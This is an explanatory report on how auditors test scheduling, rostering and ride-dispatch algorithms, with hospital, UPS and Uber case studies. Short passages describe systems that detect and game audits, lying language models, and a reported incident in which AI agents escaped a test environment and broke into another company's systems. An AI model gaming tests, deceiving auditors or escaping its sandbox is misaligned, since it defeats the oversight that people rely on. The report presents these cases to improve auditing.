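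Simulation lets an auditor test conditions that have not occurred, and trading firms use it to test algorithms before release. The results depend on how well the simulation matches reality. Suppose each of the four A operations has a 10% chance of overrunning. A simulation that treats the overruns as independent will show all four overrunning on one day in 10,000. But if the actual cause is a shortage of anaesthetists that delays every operation on one day in ten, all four will overrun that often, and a plan that looked safe in the simulation could cause regular overtime.

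Testing the scheduler alone can also miss faults in its connections to other software, such as a bed-booking system that receives the plan too late. Davis and colleagues point out that aviation audits look for system-level faults by testing the whole system. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people and in which integration failures played a major part.

In a replay, the auditor reruns the system on the record of a real day. If she changes nothing and gets the same plan, she has good evidence that the record is complete. She can then correct one input and see whether the plan changes. For instance, correcting the duration of operation A from 6 hours to 7 shows that two B patients lost their places because of the error.

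An auditor needs more than saved inputs to replay a run exactly, because many systems use random numbers and a solver with a time limit may get further on a faster computer. Nair and colleagues found that for one learned system, renumbering the inputs changed the size of the answer in 36.4% of tests, even with the same random seed. When they repeated their power-grid tests on a different operating system, some discrepancies changed in size by up to 53%, though every test still gave the same verdict. A language-model agent may be harder still to replay if its developer has withdrawn the version the hospital used.

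Replaying a recorded day with a deliberate change also becomes less reliable as the replayed day goes on. If a learned policy starts a different operation at nine, a different theatre may be free at ten, but the record shows only what followed the original choice. The auditor has to simulate the rest, so the result depends on the quality of the simulation.

### Systems that change, and systems that pass only the test

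A clean sample is evidence about the version that made those decisions. If the hospital updates its system every month, the auditor needs 300 hours a year to review 300 decisions after each update and keep the limit at 1%. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46%.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes that auditors continuously monitor whether a system in use breaks stated constraints, and measure the uncertainty as part of the result. This fits scheduling systems well, but it needs data on outcomes, which may arrive late or never. For example, a hospital that postpones an operation doesn't learn how the patient would have fared if it had been done on time.

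Testing from outside also needs agreement on the criteria. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants, citing racial disparities in how often it wrongly predicted reoffending. The developer replied that its scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups. More monitoring could not have settled which standard should apply.

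A system may also behave differently during a test. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Cen and Alur say that people can easily change their behaviour when audited, whereas a black-box audit of AI is guaranteed to reflect how the AI would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the same system that makes the real decisions, under the same conditions.

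In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well an auditor could catch a developer who cheats in this way. They trained about 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who answers the auditor's query with the system's real response to a different, carefully chosen input. A detector that saw only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. Detection improved when the auditor could see the classifier's raw scores and internal calculations.

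The auditor can also try to catch cheating by comparing the test answers with records of live decisions. Those records should come from a source the developer doesn't control, such as trip data that drivers have collected themselves. Someone has to build cheating into an ordinary solver, and inspecting the code or settings might reveal it. A language model may recognise a test without anyone having planned it, so an auditor of an agent should make test cases look as much like ordinary work as possible.

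### Is outside access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that, besides inputs and outputs, auditors need white-box access to a system's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to its documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. According to the paper, white-box access lets auditors search more effectively for inputs that make a system fail and study how it reaches its outputs, while outside-the-box access helps them design tests and trace problems to their sources. The paper adds that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. For example, the sampling formula's 1% limit depends on future cases resembling the sampled ones.

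Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm-auditing company, replied on her blog in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She takes the five limitations that Casper and colleagues list and rejects each one as an objection to black-box audits:

| Casper and colleagues | O'Neil |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs, so auditors have to guess which ones matter | Auditors should use all the historical data they can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
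| Auditors can't study the components separately | An audit should establish whether something is wrong, not where |
| A system can pass a test for discrimination and still have flawed reasoning | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system passes a good set of tests consistently |
| Black-box explanations are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
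| The tests give little help with repairs | Repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who did them would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil's argument is persuasive for systems with a long record of decisions about people, such as a year of operating theatre lists. But her audits need more cooperation than the term "black-box" suggests, because a company or regulator has to provide the historical data. Past data also reveal little about a new version of a system or a disaster that has not happened yet. Casper and colleagues focus more on such cases, and much of their evidence comes from attacks on image classifiers and language models.

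The dispute also matters less for some systems than for others. A hospital that uses a conventional solver can give the auditor the written model, so the auditor has little reason to spend weeks on black-box tests to infer that B is worth 4 points. A learned policy's internal numbers are harder to interpret, so outcomes and training records may be more useful. A hospital that rents a language model from a developer may have only black-box access itself.

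Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. In a later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they argue that black-box access should be the required minimum. Whether an auditor needs more access depends on what she wants to find out.

### How much access, data and computing power?

Goyal and colleagues tested that dependence by varying how much of a system the auditor could see, how many queries she could make, and how large a detector she could train, then measuring how well she did. They studied two other tasks besides catching the cheating developer.

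One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. With larger detectors, increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing more of the system's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This supports O'Neil's view for questions about group outcomes, which can be answered from the outputs.

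The other task was to detect when a language model was lying. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on 3,000 examples without access to the model's internal layers averaged 0.90. Those trained on only 100 examples but with access to one internal layer averaged 0.92, and those with both 3,000 examples and internal access reached 0.98. However, on kinds of lies absent from their training, even the detectors with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67.

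None of these tasks involves a schedule or a route, and many of the comparisons use the best of 64 runs, which makes the detectors look better than they usually are. Still, the results suggest that a regulator should decide what an audit is for before deciding what access to demand. A hospital's auditor mostly needs more records to learn whether B patients wait longer than A patients. She needs to see inside the system, or to have an independent record of its real decisions, to learn whether a supplier faked its test answers.

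An auditor's time and freedom to choose her questions also matter. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation that followed. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They were not allowed to query the main model involved, so they could not run even a simple black-box test on it.

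## What have reviews of hospital scheduling found?

The clearest finding about hospital scheduling is that using an accurate prediction and an ordinary objective to schedule outpatient appointments can make Black patients wait longer than others. The evidence on nurse rosters is much weaker. It is mostly claims by one hospital company and complaints by its nurses, and the company holds most of the records that could be used to check them.

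### How a no-show prediction becomes a wait

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some clinics book more patients than they have slots. Predictive overbooking does this selectively. A machine-learning model estimates each patient's chance of attending, and an optimizer uses the estimates to decide who will share a slot. The optimizer tries to make this quantity, called the schedule cost, as small as possible:

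schedule cost = w₁ × patients' waiting time + w₂ × staff idle time + w₃ × overtime

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of lost time matters.

Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, illustrate the method with four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00 and five patients, here called Ann, Ben, Carl, Dee and Eve. Ann is booked for 9:00, Dee and Eve share the 9:30 slot, Carl is booked for 10:00 and Ben for 10:30. In this example, Ann and Ben each have a 90% chance of attending, and the other three each have a 50% chance. Everyone who attends is on time, and each appointment takes exactly 30 minutes.

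A quarter of the time, Dee and Eve both attend, and one of them waits 30 minutes. If Carl attends as well, he waits 30 minutes too. Ben waits only if all three attend. The alternative in the table gives the shared slot to Ann and Ben, and moves Dee to 9:00 and Eve to 10:30.

| Expected minutes | Dee and Eve share a slot | Ann and Ben share a slot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' waiting time, in total | 14.6 | 42.5 |
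| Staff idle time | 24.4 | 27.1 |
| Overtime | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Schedule cost, with equal weights | 42.4 | 75.7 |

The first schedule is better on all three measures, so it would score better whatever weights the clinic chose. But Carl, Dee and Eve wait 7.5 minutes on average when they attend, while Ben waits less than four and Ann never waits.

The predictions in this example are exactly right, so the unequal waits come from the objective, which adds up everyone's minutes without regard to who spends them. If attendance differs between racial groups, the waits will too. Shanklin and colleagues report that Black patients in the United States have been more likely to arrive late or miss appointments, which they link largely to low income. If Carl, Dee and Eve are Black and Ann and Ben are not, the optimizer has put every Black patient in or just after the shared slot without using race.

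A prediction can also be unfair to one patient even when it is accurate for the group. Carl's 50% describes patients with records like his, so he still gets the slot after the double booking even if he is certain to come this time. Shanklin and colleagues add that the system may affect its own later predictions, since patients who have had bad experiences may stop seeking care, and their absences then enter the data.

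### A 30% longer wait

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied this problem mathematically and then tested their conclusions on simulated data and on real data from a large specialty clinic, where Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss appointments. Jercich reports in *Study*, a news report on the research, that the data set covered about 40,000 appointments and that the clinic was on the East Coast. State-of-the-art scheduling made the Black patients in the data wait about 30% longer than the others.

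That figure appears to describe schedules the researchers generated from the clinic's data, not waits timed in the waiting room. It is also a ratio, so a 30% difference is three minutes if other patients wait 10 minutes and 18 minutes if they wait an hour. An auditor would also want the difference in minutes and the number of patients who had very long waits.

A clerk who reviewed bookings one at a time would miss the gap, since Carl's booking shows only a valid slot and a reasonable prediction. Someone also has to read the objective to find the cause.

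Shanklin and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier study, compare four remedies. Two of them change the prediction:

- **No individual prediction.** The clinic assumes that every patient has the same chance of attending, equal to the average.
- **No socio-economic data.** The model still makes individual predictions, but without postcode, marital status, employment status and similar facts.

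The others keep the prediction and change the objective:

- **Race-aware objective.** The optimizer counts the waiting time of the racial group that it expects to wait longest, instead of the waiting time of all patients.
- **Race-unaware objective.** The optimizer counts the waiting time of the individual patients who are likely to wait longest, whatever their race.

| Method | Racial gap in average wait | Loss of schedule quality |
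|---|---|---|
| Usual predictive overbooking | About 30% | None (the baseline) |
| No individual prediction | None | 14% |
| No socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | Not statistically significant | 1% |

Removing the socio-economic data, probably the first fix most people would try, leaves a third of the gap because the model still receives the number of appointments each patient has missed, which correlates with race.

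The race-aware objective does best on this evidence. Samorani and colleagues conclude that it achieves both efficiency and fairness, while the race-unaware methods do not. Shanklin and colleagues view the race-unaware objective more favorably and say it largely avoids the trade-off. Reducing the gap from 30% to 8% is a big improvement, but the race-aware objective does better on both measures.

The gap in waiting times is not enough to judge any of these remedies, because a clinic could close it by making non-Black patients wait longer. Schedule quality, which includes everyone's waiting time, fell by only 1% under the race-aware objective. This suggests that non-Black patients' waits did not increase on a large scale. An auditor could check by comparing each group's average wait before and after the change.

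Shanklin and colleagues also suggest quotas. If 30% of patients are Black, the clinic might require that Black patients get at least 20% of the desirable slots and other patients at least 60%. Laufer and colleagues' objection to constraints applies here, since the optimizer isn't rewarded for exceeding the minimum. The schedule could give Black patients only 20% of the desirable slots every day and still meet the quota.

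The legal position in the United States is not very clear. Writing in 2022, Shanklin and colleagues said that the law regulated explicit use of data such as race in housing, lending and hiring but not in healthcare. They thought regulators were fairly unlikely to prohibit race-aware booking because booking, unlike diagnosis, may not be a critical task. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act against discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". As issued, the rule covers tools that support clinical decisions, and the department's commentary excludes patient scheduling unrelated to those decisions. A no-show score that a clinic uses only for double booking is therefore probably outside that part of the rule, while a tool that orders a waiting list by medical urgency is probably inside it. Section 1557's general ban on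 racial discrimination in federally funded healthcare applies to booking in either case.

### A no-show model in 12 Texas clinics

Shanklin and colleagues advise changing the objective when the predictions are good and changing the prediction when they are poor. A clinic therefore needs to know how good its predictions are, and it often buys them from a supplier. More than 142 healthcare organisations use a no-show model from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) independently tested the first version of that model in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*.

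The researchers used records from 12 community clinics in north Texas that belong to JPS Health Network, a safety-net system that treats many uninsured patients. For each of 92,457 adults, they looked at the first scheduled appointment between May 2022 and April 2023, excluding walk-in and same-day visits. Patients missed 23% of these appointments.

The model was rather poor at distinguishing patients who missed appointments from those who didn't. Its AUC was 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

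Calibration is a separate question. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk miss their appointments. The total number of no-shows this model predicted was within about 1% of the number that occurred, but its individual predictions were too extreme, which a clinic would miss if it compared only the totals. The calibration slope was 0.41, compared with 1 for a well-calibrated model. If the model is right about a patient at the average risk of 23%, then a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has a real risk of roughly 33%, and one with a predicted risk of 10% has a real risk of roughly 17%.

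The results also differed by race and ethnicity.

| Patients | AUC | Predicted ÷ actual no-shows | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Hispanic | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 0.60 | 1.05 | 0.52 |
| Non-Hispanic, other groups or not recorded | 0.53 | 1.27 | 0.18 |

For Black patients, the model distinguished no-shows from other patients about as well as it did overall, but it predicted 14% fewer no-shows than occurred. In the last row, it predicted 27% more than occurred, and its scores were barely better than guessing.

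An auditor can't tell whether an underestimate harms Black patients without knowing what the clinic does with the score. Agovi and colleagues had outreach in mind, meaning extra contact with patients likely to miss an appointment. A patient whose score is too low could then miss a useful call, and they warn of such missed opportunities for some racial and ethnic groups. In an overbooking system, the same error might help some Black patients by moving them out of the shared slots.

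Even a weak model can be worth using for phone calls. Agovi and colleagues measured this with net benefit, which rewards each correct alarm and subtracts a penalty for each false one:

net benefit = (correct alarms − false alarms × t ÷ (1 − t)) ÷ number of patients

Here t is the risk above which the clinic makes a call. At t = 25%, a false alarm is counted as doing a third as much harm as a correct alarm does good. The model did modestly better than calling everyone or calling nobody at some thresholds between 20% and 30%. But this benefit vanished when the researchers defined a no-show as the model's second version does. When they instead applied the model's own criteria for which patients to include, the benefit appeared at thresholds between 30% and 45%. They had only one prediction per patient, made three to seven days before the appointment, and other health systems may get different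 results.

The study did not test schedules, so it cannot show whether the model made anyone wait longer. A clinic that used these scores for overbooking would need to generate schedules with and without them and compare waiting times, idle time and overtime for each group. If the scores separate patients this poorly, prediction would probably help less than it did in Samorani and colleagues' work. The 14% loss from abandoning individual predictions comes from one clinic and one set of predictions, and a clinic with a worse model would lose less by giving it up.

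### Timpani and the nurses

Nurse rostering systems use the same sequence of prediction and optimization to schedule staff instead of patients. HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital group in the United States, built one called Timpani with the data company Palantir. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* reports how HCA managers described it at a Palantir event. The software combines a forecast of patient demand with a profile of each nurse's possible roles and preferred shifts to generate a roster, which a manager then reviews. The description omits the software's objective and which preferences it may override.

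In its own statements, HCA mainly claims that Timpani saves managers time. It told the same event that making a roster used to take 10 to 20 hours a month and now took one hour. HCA Healthcare (2025) says that Timpani has saved nursing leaders hundreds of hours since it began at nine sites in 2023, and that it gives shifts the right mix of experience.

The hour saved is also an hour less of review. Suppose a unit has 40 nurses who each work three shifts a week, which makes about 520 shifts a month. A manager who approves the monthly roster in an hour has about seven seconds for each shift. She may use that time well if the software flags the doubtful cases. Otherwise, she is working under conditions that produce automation bias, and her approval is weak evidence that the roster is safe.

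Nurses describe Timpani very differently. The AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the AI industry, published a study by Wells and Park (2026) in *AI Comes for Nursing*. According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), nurses in the study said that Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row, ignored their requests for days off and, in one case, left an intensive care shift badly understaffed. If each shift lasted 12 hours, the usual length in American acute hospitals, six shifts add up to 72 hours of work.

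Wells and Park spoke to 16 registered nurses from six states in eight focus groups, and about 60 nurses came to a later workshop. All of them belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has criticised hospitals' use of AI. The report opens with Susan, a fictional composite nurse who spends a week looking for someone with the power to override the scheduling system. Her story illustrates the complaint, but it is not a real case that an investigator could look up.

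HCA replied that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure the effect of the software, which more than 130 of its hospitals now use. Wells and Park accept that they can't say how common these experiences are. But 16 people are enough to show that a problem is worth investigating, and Wells defends such studies by arguing that independent research on these tools is scarce. HCA could find out how common the experiences are much more easily than the nurses could, because a simple search of its rosters would show how many nurses worked six shifts in a row.

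WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports a union survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani. The survey found that the software made shifts more likely to be understaffed or to have the wrong mix of skills. Amanda Hollingshead, who works in an HCA emergency department in Sarasota, told WUSF that her department now starts the day with fewer staff. She said that agency nurses work partial shifts when they aren't needed, while gaps remain at the busiest times. She also reported longer waits for patients and delays to laboratory tests and medication. According to Cardinal & Pine, Rebecca Speas, a cardiac nurse in North Carolina, said that the software often recommends "a skeleton crew" and does not account for specialised training.

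These are allegations by people who saw the shifts, and some are specific enough to check. The survey measured nurses' beliefs about the cause and had no comparison group of hospitals without the software. The union also had a stake in the dispute, because WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) notes that it was starting contract negotiations at 18 HCA facilities when it organised the December protest in Tampa. HCA and Palantir have at least as much at stake. Palantir has called the union's claims baseless and says its software gets patients into beds faster and prevents deaths, but that claim also needs evidence.

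HCA says that a manager reviews each roster, but National Nurses United says that Timpani takes local managers out of staffing decisions. Both could be true if a local manager signs a roster after someone else has fixed the number of nurses. National Nurses United also treats Timpani and HCA Inspire as two names for one product, while Cardinal & Pine describes HCA Inspire as a different platform, so an auditor would have to establish which system and version each hospital runs before comparing results.

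### Which records would settle the dispute?

HCA's claims and the nurses' complaints could both be true, because software can save managers many hours and still leave shifts understaffed. Neither side has published figures that test the other's account.

A short-staffed shift can also have several causes that look the same on the ward. Suppose a ward has 24 patients and a target of one nurse for every four, so it needs six nurses, but only five are working. The forecast might have predicted only 20 patients. Someone might have changed the target to one nurse for every five patients, which rounds up to five nurses. The software might have found no sixth nurse it could assign within its rules, or its settings might have favoured leaving the place empty over using overtime. The roster might also have listed six nurses, one of whom was ill.

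Only the third of these is a fault in the optimizer, if it is a fault at all. A lower target is a decision by management, and replacing Timpani with a spreadsheet would leave it in place. The auditor would need these records to tell the causes apart:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Staffing targets, with the date and author of each change | Whether HCA planned for fewer nurses |
| Demand forecasts and actual patient numbers, hour by hour | Whether the forecast missed the busy periods |
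| Proposed rosters, with nurses' requests and qualifications | Whether the software ignored requests, skills or rest between shifts |
| Overrides, including requests that managers refused | Whether local managers could change the roster, and how often they did |
| Shifts actually worked, including agency and partial shifts | Whether the hospital carried out the plan |
| Waiting times, delayed medication and patient harm | Whether staffing affected care |

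The proposed rosters are especially important, and a hospital can easily lose them by saving only the final version. Without them, an auditor who finds a bad roster cannot tell whether a manager approved a bad proposal or changed a good one. Auditors also need disciplinary records, because a union leader told WGCU that the app was "incorrectly disciplining nurses". To check that claim, an auditor would compare each disciplinary notice with the roster the nurse could see at the time.

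To find out whether Timpani caused a change, the auditor needs to compare hospitals that had it with hospitals that didn't. HCA introduced it at nine sites in 2023 and reached more than 130 hospitals by late 2026, so both groups existed for much of that time. Suppose understaffed shifts rose from 10% to 16% at the hospitals that adopted it first, and from 10% to 14% over the same period at hospitals without it. A before-and-after study of the early adopters would attribute a rise of six percentage points to the software, but subtracting the four-point rise at the other hospitals leaves only two.

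That calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the software. It would be misleading if HCA had started with hospitals already struggling to find nurses, or had cut staffing targets when it installed the software. The auditor could check for earlier struggles by comparing the hospitals' trends before 2023, and for cuts by comparing the dated staffing targets.

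Deaths and serious injuries matter most, but they are rare and have many causes, so a change might not be detectable in one hospital's figures for years. Delays are more common and easier to trace. In Sarasota, for example, the auditor could compare the time from each patient's arrival to the first laboratory result before and after the department began using Timpani, matching patients by hour of arrival.

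## How are routing, delivery and ride-dispatch systems audited?

Companies that move parcels, meals and passengers use software to decide the order of a driver's stops, who gets each job, who can work at busy times and how much the work pays. Like the nurses who use Timpani, drivers see only their own part of the result.

Suppose Nadia and Tom drive for the same ride-hailing company, and two passengers are waiting.

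| Minutes to reach | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2 | 3 |
| Tom | 4 | 9 |

The software sends Nadia to passenger 2, although passenger 1 is nearer. This is better for the fleet because the two pickups take 7 minutes in total, compared with 11 if she took the nearer one. But Nadia can't see Tom, the other driver, on her phone. She might suspect that the company is punishing her for turning down earlier jobs, and her own records would look the same if it were. The company could give her a contrastive explanation, that sending her to passenger 1 would have added four minutes to the total, but an auditor would need data on the whole fleet to check it.

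| Decision | What the driver sees | What an auditor also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Order of stops | Today's route | The map, delivery times promised to customers, and other possible orders |
| Job assignment | The jobs offered to her | Every open job and available driver at that moment |
| Working time | The shifts she can book | The rule for ranking drivers, and who got the other shifts |
| Pay | Her own pay | The customer's price, and other drivers' pay for similar jobs |

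### Driving the planned route

*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written by five UPS employees, is an unusually frank account of how the parcel company tested its routing system, ORION. UPS expected ORION to be choosing the order of stops for 55,000 American drivers by the end of 2016. A typical driver has 140 to 160 stops a day and leaves as soon as the van is full, so the software has very little time to plan the route. An exact model took too long to solve, so the engineers used local search and other heuristics.

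Laboratory tests of route optimization at UPS predicted savings. For the first field tests, a team took the stops from a real route, optimized their order and drove the new route in a car, simulating each delivery. After several months the team concluded that drivers couldn't use the routes. UPS stopped the tests and gave the team 12 months to show that the project worked, or it would be closed.

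Some of the faults were in the map, which put customers in the wrong places and gave travel times very different from the real ones. Others came from things drivers knew that the model left out. Drivers avoided schools when pupils were leaving. They delivered to businesses early and went back to collect parcels at the end of the day, whereas the software sometimes scheduled the delivery late in the day too. Staff also loaded each van for the usual route, so a driver who visited the stops in a new order had to search for parcels.

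The engineers then built routes by hand for one van in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, because UPS had few written rules about what made a route good. They used past deliveries to limit how early or late each customer could come in the sequence, and added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. The position limits and delivery times were "soft" constraints, which the software can break but with a penalty. An auditor therefore can't assume that a plan meets every promised delivery time just because the model includes those times.

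The engineers had found that some of UPS's own performance measures worked against the new objective. During a demonstration ride in October 2007, a vice president stopped the ride halfway to ask whether the company had been telling its drivers to do the wrong thing for years and rewarding them for it.

### Where did the savings come from?

An auditor measuring what a routing system saves should compare the odometer distances of the usual and optimized routes. Suppose a driver's usual route is 100 miles on the map and 103 on the odometer, and the optimized route is 90 on the map and 98 on the odometer. The real saving is 5 miles. Comparing the two map distances gives 10, and comparing the optimized route's map distance with the usual route's odometer distance gives 13. Map errors don't reliably cancel out, because an optimizer tends to pick roads that the map lists as shorter than they are.

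In 2008 UPS tried ORION on every route at a delivery centre in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers. It tested the whole centre so that it would not count a gain on one route that came at the expense of another. At first the overall result did not improve. UPS then added staff to correct its data and maps, simulate the routes and train the drivers and managers. After that, the benefits were significant. UPS repeated the test at two more centres in 2009 and later at eight others.

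These tests are good evidence that the whole package works, but they don't isolate the algorithm's contribution. Preparation took an average of six working days per route, and the better maps and newly trained managers might have shortened the old routes even without ORION. To separate the effects, UPS would have needed to give some centres the map corrections and training without the algorithm.

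Holland and colleagues expect ORION, which cost more than $295 million to build and deploy, to save $300 million to $400 million a year. An outsider can convert that forecast into miles and minutes. Levis, one of the project's leaders, says in Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* that cutting one mile per driver per day saves $50 million a year, and cutting one minute saves $14.6 million. At those rates, each driver would have to drive 6 to 8 fewer miles a day if all the savings came from distance, or save about 21 to 27 minutes a day if they all came from time. Odometers and time sheets would show whether reductions of that size occurred.

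An audit of miles alone would not show how drivers use the time that better routes save. INFORMS (2016), the professional society that gave UPS an award for its routing system, ORION, quotes a driver from the company's presentation who used to make 110 stops a day and now makes 115 to 118 in the same number of hours. He was pleased with the system, but 5% to 7% more stops is also a heavier workload.

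UPS still encourages drivers to use their own judgement, according to Transport Topics, so an auditor needs both the planned route and the driven one. A single driver who leaves the plan may have made a mistake, but if every driver leaves it at the same junction, the map is probably wrong. From 2005, UPS put satellite positioning in its vans and handheld computers, and it used the data to correct its maps in a similar way. UPS has more recently announced a version that recalculates routes during the day as traffic and orders change. An auditor of that version would need every route it issued, with the time of each, because a driver who seems to have ignored the morning's plan may have followed a later one.

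### Workers who pool their records

UPS could test ORION, its routing software, with direct access to the system, but drivers who want to check a company's software have to start from their own records. One driver's records can't show whether a pay change affected everyone.

Dana Calacci and Alex Pentland tried to solve this problem for workers at Shipt, an American delivery company, in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, describe the resulting Shipt Calculator as a tool built with non-profit worker groups to track and share combined pay data. The tool showed that a new pay algorithm had affected workers inconsistently. Such effects are hard to detect because a worker whose pay falls can't tell whether she is unlucky, and a company that reports only the average can truthfully say that little has changed. But such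 a tool covers only workers who choose to use it, and those who have lost money have more reason to do so.

For their audit of Uber in the United Kingdom, Binns and colleagues instead used data obtained under data protection law, which lets people request a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made the requests for 258 drivers, who volunteered their data for the research. The files covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Because they came from Uber's internal systems, they included details that drivers don't see on their screens, including the fares that passengers paid.

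The researchers wanted to know what changed when Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. Until then Uber had taken a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. Afterwards it set the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

Pay per hour depends on which hours count. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counts the time that a driver spends logged in and waiting. These are the averages before drivers' own costs, such as fuel and insurance:

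| Average pay per hour, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting included (tribunal) | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Waiting excluded (Uber) | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Comparing the rows shows that most of the fall came from longer waits. Drivers were on a job for about 60% of their logged-in time in the first year and about 53% in the second. Uber doesn't pay for waiting, so a larger pool of idle drivers costs it little. An optimizing system that counts only paid time does not penalize long waits.

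But pricing may not have caused those waits. Drivers in a workshop with the researchers blamed a recruitment campaign that had put many new cars on the road. Binns and colleagues accept that their study can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

### How an average of 25% can hide a larger cut

The audit's clearest finding is about Uber's share of the fare, called the take rate:

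take rate = (passenger's fare − driver's pay) ÷ passenger's fare

After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its mean take rate was still 25%, and the median was 29%. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber had earlier responded to press reports of rates as high as 47% by saying that these were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its take rate had been stable for years. The mean supports Uber's claims.

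The mean take rate understates Uber's share of the total fares, though, because Uber took a higher percentage of expensive ones. For example, if Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the mean take rate is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, which is 34%. Binns and colleagues calculate that the money left for Uber after paying the driver rose from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour on a job, an increase of 38%. These figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation, which probably accounts for part of the increase.

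Uber also calculates the rate differently from the researchers, and an auditor would want both versions. In the weekly averages it began showing drivers around the end of 2024, Uber deducts passengers' discounts and charges such as road tolls from its own share. The researchers did not deduct these, partly because they regard a discount as Uber's choice.

Among the 114 drivers with records for the whole year before and the whole year after, 93 (82%) earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The share may be different among all of Britain's 100,000 or so Uber drivers. All the files date from October 2023 or later, when drivers whose pay had just fallen had good reason to ask for their data. Drivers who had already quit were probably less likely to ask. The sample is also somewhat younger than the trade. The take rates are less open to this objection because drivers could no longer see Uber's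 cut, so it could hardly have prompted them to sign up.

The finding that pay became less predictable is weaker. The researchers trained models on one year's trips to predict pay in another, and scored them with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. They conclude that drivers' experience had lost much of its value, but their table also shows that a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023 and 0.83 on 2024. If trips from 2017 predict pay under dynamic pricing that well, the −54 may come from something odd in the 2022 data.

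In February 2022 Uber changed its systems, and the data field that had held the passenger's fare no longer did. The researchers therefore lost take rates for the year just before dynamic pricing. Uber's files also had no trip number linking payments to journeys, so the researchers had to match them by time. Workers' data can be excellent evidence of pay and hours, but the company being audited decides what the files contain and can change them without warning.

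### Inspecting Foodinho

A driver's file also doesn't include the jobs that went to other people, or the full rule for allocating jobs. An official investigator can ask for both. *Inside the black box*, a guide for trade unions from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, distinguishes outcome audits, which examine how decisions affect people, from process audits of documents and design and from code audits. The Uber study would be an outcome audit. Code audits are rare because few companies allow them.

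The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, has investigated the delivery company Foodinho twice. Foodinho belongs to the Spanish company Glovo and had 19,000 riders in Italy at the time of the first case, according to Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021). Riders booked shifts through an app, and the company used an "excellence score" to decide who got which. The inspection revealed how Foodinho calculated it, which the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* sets out:

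| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Customers' ratings | 15% |
| Business partners' ratings | 5% |
| Work in high-demand hours | 35% |
| Orders delivered | 10% |
| Productivity on the platform | 35% |

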